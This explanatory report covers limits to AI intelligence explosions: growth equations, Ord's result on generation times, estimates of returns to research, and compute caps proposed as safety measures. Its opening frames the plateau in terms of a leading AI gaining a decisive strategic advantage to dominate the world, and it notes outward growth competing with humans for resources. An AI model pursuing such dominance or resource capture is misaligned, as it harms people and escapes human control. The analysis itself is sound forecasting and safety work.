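# Physical limits to intelligence growth and what a plateau would mean for the strategic position of a self-improving AI

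## What would it mean for intelligence to stop growing?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger, the result could be an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast, accelerating growth in AI capability. No physical process grows without end, so an intelligence explosion would at some point reach a plateau, a period in which growth has nearly stopped. The height of the plateau determines how capable the most advanced AI could become. Its timing affects whether rivals could catch up before the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chose to.

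### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), gave the idea its classic form. His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human can.
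4. Those machines would be better designers in turn and would design machines that are better still, and so on. (This step assumes that improvement can continue.)
5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

By Good's definition, such a machine would be better at design than its human makers. The definition does not establish how many further rounds of design would succeed or how much each would add. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left the repetition implicit.

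David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). His "proportionality thesis" holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also described how the thesis might fail. For example, a 10 percent gain in one generation might yield only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if the generations continued forever, intelligence would rise only about 21 percent above its starting level, and growth would nearly stop after about six generations.

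Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to cover both cases in which humans still do almost all of the research and cases in which AI does all of it. He also includes processes whose gains soon taper off. In that sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. For example, researchers have used AI to find more efficient ways to multiply matrices, a core operation in neural networks.

### Three feedback loops and a common unit

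AI capability depends on both software and the chips that run it, so AI can contribute to its own improvement in several ways. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, each with its own delay between AI doing the work and better AI resulting from it.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay |
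|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies: algorithms, training data, improvements made after training | About three months to train a new leading model; less for improvements made after training |
| Chip technology | Research and design at semiconductor firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into factories and print a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running chip factories, with robots doing the physical work | Years to build new factories |

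The paper predicts that AI will take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the necessary data themselves. It predicts that factory work will come last, because it needs advanced robotics, and that the delays will shrink as AI speeds up technology in general, for instance by inventing quicker ways to build a factory.

Researchers compare the loops in units of effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computing, a company's effective compute triples even with no new chips. Because such factors multiply, researchers usually count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Twelve orders of magnitude are a factor of a trillion.

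*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates the recent pace of growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. It stresses that each factor is uncertain, and cites a more recent estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would double the total.

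The loops need not stop at the same time. In one scenario that Forethought considers plausible, rapid growth driven by software slows after about three orders of magnitude, and more gradual growth driven by chips follows later. The period between them would be a temporary plateau.

### Four meanings of "limit"

A claim that intelligence growth has a limit can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

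A plateau can mean a ceiling on capability, a level that no system passes whatever its resources. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. A computer can easily learn a perfect strategy for the game, and after that extra intelligence can't improve its play. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but that search is far too large to carry out in practice, so chess programs can keep getting closer to the ceiling without reaching it. The real world is much richer than either game, and Hutter leaves open whether it has such a ceiling. Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and might find some chaotic systems impossible to predict.

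Growth can continue forever even if its rate has a ceiling. Ord thinks the most likely cause of such a ceiling is a minimum generation time, the time that one round of the self-improvement loop takes. Some rounds take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method, and some take seconds, such as rewriting the scaffold (the supporting program through which a model uses tools and plans its work). Very quick loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements early unless other parts change too. If a full round took at least a month and each round doubled capability, capability could grow by a factor of at most 4,096 a year, but it could keep growing at that rate without reaching a plateau.

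Many physical limits concern how much useful thought a system can get from a kilogram of matter, a joule of energy or a given number of chips. Hutter distinguishes inward from outward explosions. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, until it reaches the best arrangement that physics allows. In an outward explosion, ever more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency, until all the matter within reach is used up. A system that had reached its efficiency limit could still grow outward. Hutter regards outward growth as the dangerous kind for everyone else, because it competes with them for resources. On the largest scale, it would also be slow. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and Ord observes that growth beyond it would be cubic, because at a constant speed of expansion the volume within reach rises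 only with the cube of the elapsed time.

Practical bottlenecks are obstacles that more time, more money or a new idea would remove. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a shortage of good training data, the cost of chips and energy, and the rising difficulty of research itself. For each, they name a possible solution, such as replacing human text with data from simulations. They do not claim to know which obstacles will only slow progress and which could halt it for years. A whole technical approach can also be a bottleneck. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may use its computing power far less effectively than is possible.

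The cause of a plateau affects the competition between a leader and its rivals. A limit set by physics is the same for every developer, but if a shortage of chips or data stops the leader, a rival with more of them may overtake it.

### Why early growth gives little warning

Growth that ends in a plateau usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat. The standard equation for it is the logistic equation,

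dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where A is the growing quantity, k its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the subtracted term is negligible, and what remains is the equation for exponential growth. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

The difference appears late, for example in a quantity that starts at 1, doubles each period at first and has a ceiling of one million.

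| Periods elapsed | Pure exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 31,700 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 512,000 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | about 971,000 |

After fifteen periods the S-curve is only 3 percent below the exponential. In general, its percentage shortfall is about equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. An observer whose measurements are accurate to within 10 percent would therefore notice no difference until the quantity reached about a tenth of its ceiling, and growth would pass its fastest point a little over three periods later. Measures of AI capability are less accurate than that, so the smoothness of past progress is poor evidence about the height of the ceiling for either side of the argument. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to bend AI-driven research into an S-shape, and they say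 the point at which this happens is unknown.

### How the choice of measure changes the picture

The example assumed a quantity that people agree how to measure. Intelligence has no agreed scale, and the shape of its growth depends on which scale a researcher picks.

In chess, for example, players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against that opponent grow exponentially, reaching ten to one after four years, a hundred to one after eight and a thousand to one after twelve. Ord concludes that there may be no clear answer to whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially.

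This weakens one common argument for diminishing returns. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* notes that the transistor count of the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. It cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If "linear" means linear in Elo points, the result for chess and Go depends on the choice of scale. The other three areas do not use Elo ratings, so this objection does not apply to them.

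Some scales can even make a modest achievement look infinite. Ord's example is mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 90 percent of its tasks right fails once in every ten tasks, while one that gets 99 percent right fails once in a hundred, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails once in a thousand. If a system's reliability climbs steadily and reaches 100 percent on some date, its mean time between failures goes to infinity on that date. This is possible because an infinite value here means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

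Hutter makes the same point with chess, measuring a program's skill I on a scale where perfect play scores 1. As I rises to 1, the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, though the program has only become perfect at chess. He finds the original scale more sensible because perfect play is hardly infinitely better than nearly perfect play.

Ord extends the warning to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon developed by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but a system could reach it and still be poor at learning new skills.

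Progress can also be mistaken for a plateau when the scale has a maximum. On a scale that stops at 100 percent, a move from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is almost invisible, even though failures have become ten times rarer. Logarithmic scales are safer in this respect. They turn exponential growth into a straight line, but they cannot make endless growth level off.

### More intelligent, faster or more numerous

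More effective compute does not necessarily mean more intelligence, because developers can use it to run the same system faster or to run more copies. Hutter calls a rapid rise in computing resources a "speed explosion" and argues that it can occur without an intelligence explosion.

Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If the computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that events outside appear to slow down. If it adds inhabitants without giving each more computing power, no individual becomes much more intelligent. The society as a whole might, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear evidence that group intelligence keeps rising with numbers. Speeding up only the minds is more useful, because they can think for longer about each observation, but there may be a limit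 to what they can extract from a fixed amount of information. Hutter also remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster.

In practice, the boundary between speed and intelligence is less sharp. Many programs make better decisions when they have more time to search, so running them faster can make them somewhat more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues add that running more copies of a system would not make each copy more capable, but the copies could form large organisations that achieve far more than any one of them.

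An AI's power could therefore keep growing after its intelligence stops. Hutter reasons that if intelligence has an upper bound, systems that reach it can differ only in speed and available information. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, however much faster one thinks. But in a race to design a weapon or secure a computer network, speed would matter, and so would the number of copies each side could run.

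## Can self-improvement grow without bound in theory?

Mathematical models of recursive self-improvement usually start from a rule that connects how fast a system improves with how capable it already is. The most common rule is

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here A is a measure of capability, such as the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Whenever A doubles, its rate of increase is multiplied by 2^p.

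If p is 0, capability has no effect on the rate, and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, better systems improve faster, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. This is singular growth, in which A would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation continued to hold.

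The time A takes to climb from 1 to H is the sum of the times it spends at each level on the way, which is (H^(1−p) − 1) / (k(1−p)), or ln H / k when p is 1. For the table, we assume that k is 1 per year and that nothing slows growth until A reaches the ceiling.

| Exponent p | Time to a ceiling of 1,000 | Time to a ceiling of one trillion | Extra time for the higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.9 years | 1,251 years | 1,236 years |
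| 1 | 6.9 years | 27.6 years | 20.7 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 5.0 years | 1.2 years |

When growth is singular, the height of the ceiling has little effect on when A reaches it. At p = 1.2, A reaches a trillion just before the end of the fifth year and would reach infinity a week later. At p = 0.8, A reaches a thousand in 15 years but takes more than a millennium to reach a trillion.

The three cases look similar at first. The first doubling takes about 8.9 months at p = 0.8, 8.3 months at p = 1 and 7.8 months at p = 1.2.

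### Where the exponent comes from

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives the exponent from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, technology A improves according to

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, for example, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of progress. The exponent β is above 0 and describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

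With a constant number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed past exponential growth to exponential population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power C that they run on multiplied by the efficiency A with which they use it. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

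dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the same form as dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore singular exactly when λ is larger than β.

Economists often express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. This is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles the efficiency of the AI researchers, who then do more than twice as much research, and the loop accelerates.

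The ratio r and the exponent p exceed 1 in the same cases, but their values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but p is only 1.05. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1 per year, A becomes infinite in year 10 in the first case and year 20 in the second. An estimate of r can therefore show whether a loop accelerates, but not how quickly. The two are easy to confuse because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, while Forethought uses it for the ratio.

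In this derivation, A is the efficiency of AI that can already do research as well as a human. Ord points out that the equation therefore models an explosion in the amount of AI labour and does not directly model AI becoming more intelligent. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds this to the model. Labour then contributes only a share α of the research input, and the condition for acceleration becomes λα/β > 1. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and α at 0.7, r falls from 1.2 to 0.84 and p from 1.1 to 0.92. A fixed supply of chips for experiments can turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one, even if the AI researchers keep getting more efficient.

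In the growth table, A rose freely until it hit the ceiling, but the same Forethought model assumes that improvements get harder on the way up. In the model, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Acceleration stops well before the ceiling, when r falls to 1. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is twelve orders of magnitude away, acceleration lasts for only the first two. If r starts at 2, it lasts for six. Under this assumption, a higher ceiling does speed up growth, because it prolongs acceleration. Forethought warns that its rule for lowering r is very specific and could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

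### Growth between exponential and singular

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is exponential when p is exactly 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when p is even slightly higher. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored what happens near this threshold. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1 per year, A becomes infinite after 5 years if p is 1.2 and after 100 years if p is 1.01, and the date keeps moving later as p approaches 1.

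Other equations fit between the two. When Moravec replaced the power of A with A(1 + ln A), where ln is the natural logarithm, he got a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. It outpaces every ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity. Squaring the factor (1 + ln A) was enough to make A reach infinity at a finite date again.

Ord gives a general test for whether growth is singular. If dA/dt = f(A) and f(A) stays above zero, each small step in A takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by f(A). Growth is singular if the total time for all the steps up to infinity is finite. He also suggests how an equation like Moravec's might arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers benefit a little from one another's discoveries, the combined rate of progress is proportional to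 A ln A. Ord regards this as a narrow possibility, since a modest amount of duplicated work or exhausted ideas would make growth slower than A ln A.

A proof that growth will never reach infinity does not show that it will be slow, because non-singular growth can be faster than singular growth over any range that matters in practice. Moravec's double exponential reaches a thousand after 2.1 years and a trillion after 3.4, while the singular curve with p = 1.2 takes 3.7 and 5.0 years. The singular curve takes the lead only when both are near 10^64.

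### Why singular growth needs ever shorter rounds

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain instantly helped to produce the next. In practice, developers must design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord's main result is that the loop's generation time determines whether growth can be singular.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and that each round takes a year and adds A² to A. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. In yearly rounds, A is only 2 after the first year, then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes a trillion in the sixth year. A is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds has taken place and each has added a finite amount. This is true for any rule that sets the size of the gains, as long as the length of a round stays fixed.

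Rounds that get shorter can make singular growth possible again. Ord's theorem says that growth in discrete rounds is singular if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The gains add up without limit, so that A eventually passes every finite level.

If only a finite number of rounds fits before a given date, A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never passes a fixed limit, however many rounds take place. If infinitely many rounds fit before a given date and their gains have no finite total, A passes every finite level before that date.

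For intelligence to grow without bound in a finite time, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows slowly but passes every limit. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is about 1.64 years. Gains may get smaller from one round to the next, as long as their sum has no limit.

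The theorem can classify growth in surprising ways. Ord considers a process whose nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. (The unit of time is arbitrary.) This process is not singular, although it takes A from 1 to more than 10^600 in about two years. Ord compares it with a process whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. After about 25 years and a trillion rounds, A has risen by only 28, yet this process is singular. The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many rounds, and a finite ceiling may stop either process long before the distinction has any effect.

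Generation time also differs from doubling time, which forecasters quote more often. In the example with yearly rounds, the sixth round multiplies A by more than three million, which is nearly 22 doublings. The average doubling time that year is about 17 days, yet AI developers still wait a full year for each new system. Doubling times can therefore fall towards zero even when singular growth is impossible.

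Research does not proceed in separate rounds, and many improvements overlap. Ord therefore also considers a continuous model, where the current rate of progress depends on capability at some earlier time. He shows that a fixed delay in this model rules out singular growth, just as a fixed round length does.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff built an early model of an intelligence explosion driven by cheaper computing. At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of this decline was proportional to the size of the computer science community, and that money could enlarge the community by buying artificial computer scientists. In the model, as computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more artificial scientists, who reduce the cost further.

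In his equations, the date at which growth becomes infinite depends on spending. If a year's budget could at first buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has, that date arrives after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it arrives after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21 and a half, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

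Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to occur. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling. New technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits had kept it falling until then, but past performance was the only reason to expect future ones to do the same. He still thought a hundredfold increase in the size of the scientific community was very likely.

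Ord uses a simplified version in which AI does all the work of speeding up computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total stays below four years however many doublings follow, and forty doublings would make computers about a trillion times faster.

A minimum generation time changes the result. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and the other 35 take a month each, for a total of 81.5 months, or about 6.8 years. With a minimum of three months, the forty doublings take almost 13 years. The height of the ceiling also matters again. With the one-month minimum, reaching a ceiling of a thousand takes 4.3 years, two and a half years less than reaching a ceiling of a trillion.

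*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) shows how sharply the outcome depends on how quickly the steps get shorter. Moravec assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge W at a rate set by total computing power V, so each new unit of knowledge takes a time of about 1/V. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, the successive times shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, and knowledge grows exponentially. If knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, total power grows as W², the times shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec had not expected such a modest change to produce a singularity.

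How far AI developers can shorten their own rounds is disputed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) names the months needed to train each new system as one of two major obstacles to a software-driven explosion, but it argues that better algorithms could keep shortening training. However, developers must divide each efficiency gain between faster training and better models. A tenfold gain in training efficiency could cut a three-month run to about nine days, or it could put ten times as much effective compute into a model that still takes three months to train.

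It seems safer to assume, as Ord does, that generation time has a minimum, because even a very capable designer needs some time to run an experiment or produce a chip. The theorem requires generation times with no minimum, so if there is one, however short, growth may still be very fast but cannot be singular.

### From human speed to a plateau

If generation time has a minimum and capability has a ceiling, an intelligence explosion would run into two separate limits. Ord divides the path he finds plausible into four phases, numbered from zero.

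| Phase | What drives it | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human researchers set the pace | Slow exponential |
| 1 | AI takes over more of the research, and generation time falls towards machine speed | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | Research is fully automated, and generation time has reached its minimum | Fast exponential |
| 3 | Capability approaches its ceiling | S-curve that levels off at a plateau |

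In the version of Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum, most of the growth comes after acceleration has ended. The accelerating period lasts almost four years but contains only five doublings, which multiply speed by 32. The monthly doublings that follow take less than three years and multiply it by about 34 billion. Someone who saw the growth rate stop rising might therefore mistake the start of the fast exponential growth for the start of the plateau.

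A low ceiling could remove some of the phases. If computing speed could rise by only a factor of 20, growth in the example would level off before the doubling time reached one month. The path also assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, a minimum generation time would make growth linear rather than exponential.

Self-improvement can be dangerous without following any of these growth curves. Ord notes that if automation made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, AI would still advance as much each year as it would in a decade at human speed.

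### What measurements can and cannot settle

In principle, a lab could estimate the exponent p in the equation dA/dt = kA^p from its own records by comparing the rate of improvement at different levels of capability. The exponent equals the rate's elasticity, which is the percentage by which the rate rises when capability rises by 1 percent. An elasticity above 1 would seem to show that growth is singular.

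Ord warns that this inference fails when the form of the equation is unknown. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve up to infinity, and measurements cover only a short stretch of it. Accelerating growth may later stop accelerating, and slow growth may speed up. A rising growth rate doesn't prove that growth is singular either. If a measure grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would outgrow every exponential but would never reach infinity.

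Moravec's double exponential is another example, because its elasticity is always above 1 yet its growth is never singular. The elasticity falls from 2 at the start to about 1.13 when A reaches a thousand and about 1.03 when A reaches a trillion. A lab that measured 1.13 could not tell this curve from a singular one without knowing how the elasticity would change later, and available measures of AI capability are too noisy to distinguish 1.03 from 0.97.

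Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it. He also recommends watching how the elasticity changes and how quickly generation times fall, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. This would help because a company can measure the time between successive systems much more directly than it can measure intelligence.

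### Can caps on power and bandwidth rule out infinity?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn the physical limits of a computing facility into proofs that its AI cannot reach infinite capability in finite time. Their main inequality is

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t),

where I is capability. The factor φ(t) is an upper limit on the useful information that the facility can process at time t. The factor Φ(I) represents self-amplification, or how much more a capable system gains from the same amount of processing.

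The preprint calculates φ from three quantities that operators can measure: electrical power, the rate at which data enter and leave the system, and the rate at which data move to and from memory. Each quantity sets a limit, and the smallest limit applies. The power limit is based on Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must turn into heat to erase one bit at a given temperature. A facility with capped power can therefore erase only a limited number of bits per second. Multiplying that number by an assumed maximum gain in capability per bit gives a cap on improvement.

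The theorem then has two requirements. First, the facility's total processing capacity over any finite period must be finite, which a cap on power or bandwidth ensures. Second, Φ(I) must pass a version of the integral test that Ord uses, which roughly means that it grows no faster than in proportion to I. If both hold, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time.

The mathematics behind the theorem is standard, but the requirement on Φ assumes much of what the theorem appears to prove. If Φ grew like I^1.2, a facility running at constant power could still follow the singular curve in the growth table, because the power cap would only fix the constant k. The power cap also depends on a fixed maximum gain per erased bit, which is a strong assumption because better algorithms get more out of each operation. This assumption also leaves out reversible computing, which erases no information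 and so is not bound by Landauer's limit, although the caps on data movement would still apply.

Jafari and colleagues propose a practical test in which operators track the elasticity of improvement and certify a system as safe if the data fail to show that it is above 1 and the other conditions hold. But noisy data can fail to show this even when the true elasticity is above 1. Ord's objection also applies, since past data cannot establish how Φ behaves at levels of capability that no system has reached.

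The preprint's preferred measure of capability is based on how close a system's error rate is to the lowest rate possible. If that lowest rate is correct, the measure has a maximum, so it can never reach infinity, whatever the facility's power supply. One of the preprint's formulas for the latest possible date of an explosion also contains an error and gives a negative time.

Caps on power and bandwidth could still help slow an AI system down. Jafari and colleagues suggest using them for this, together with evaluations that a system must pass before it can continue to improve. But a system that satisfied every condition of the theorem could grow exponentially. At the pace in the growth table, it would become a thousand times more capable in about seven years.

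## Does the evidence suggest that AI research would speed itself up?

A self-improvement loop with a fixed supply of chips accelerates only if r, the returns to AI research, is above 1. If r is below 1, growth will slow by itself, perhaps many orders of magnitude short of any physical limit. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate r because it cannot be derived from theory.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary lab in which AI does all the research. At first the lab's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months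 to write the next 18. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. A lab neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1. r is about 0.6 in the slowing lab and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

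Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, but efficiency still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from better software and more chips combined.

### Estimates from human research

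No lab has yet run without human researchers, so the estimates of r come from human research. Researchers divide the growth rate of an algorithm's efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson give a crude example that covers algorithms of every kind. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became about 28 percent more efficient each year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise readers to treat this figure with particular caution.

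The best data come from image recognition. The research institute Epoch AI estimated how quickly the computing needed to train an image recognition system fell between 2012 and 2022, and measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch has made similar estimates for four other fields.

| Field | Epoch's central estimate of r |
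|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but none concerns the large language models behind today's leading systems. Preliminary internal work at Epoch suggests that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition. A count of researchers is also a poor measure of effort, because the average newcomer to a growing field may be more or less able than the people already in it. The most serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips they used to test their ideas.

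### How 1.4 became 1.2

In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the image recognition figure and adjust it step by step for a world where AI does the research using a fixed supply of chips.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
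| Multiply by 1.45 | Prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning bring further gains | about 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Researchers no longer get more chips for experiments each year | about 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | There are no new scales of hardware with easy discoveries to make | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Researchers will have used up some of the easier gains by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 comes from two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured the computing needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to discoveries that became possible only as hardware grew.

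Small changes to these steps can move the result across the threshold. The first multiplier, for example, is a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If the other steps still change r by the same factors, a multiplier of 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, a multiplier of 2.5 gives about 1.5, and leaving the step out gives about 0.6.

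Davidson and Houlden allow for a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 percent. That probability follows almost entirely from their choice of range. They treat equal ratios within the range as equally likely, which puts about 58 percent of the probability above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The figure therefore reflects their uncertainty, and the same method would give 45 percent for a range from 0.3 to 2.7.

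Their simulations also include an immediate jump in research speed, by a factor of between 2 and 32, when AI takes over the research. They estimate a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. Much of that acceleration comes from the initial jump, so a few very fast years would be possible even if r turned out to be below 1.

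### The odds for each loop

Better software is only one of the three feedback loops. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, gives rough odds for each loop that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over the work.

| Loops that AI has taken over | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
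| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

Research has historically brought higher returns in chip technology than in software. Each doubling of spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Part of that spending paid for equipment and experiments, so the returns to thinking alone must be lower, but Forethought still expects them to exceed 1. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output doubles when input doubles, and any improvement in the robots' design raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although innovation has so far more than made up for such shortages.

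Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate AI progress alone may do so together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models one loop that runs through better algorithms and others that run through revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and data. In this model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. An algorithm loop with a strength of 0.7 would not be enough by itself, but adding revenue loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1.

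These odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. Cunningham and colleagues report that one such obstacle, local opposition, led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Do good ideas run out too quickly?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that a self-improving system's intelligence is unlikely to keep accelerating. He calls the opposing belief the "growth assumption" and thinks the arguments of Chalmers and others give this very strong claim far too little support. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s.

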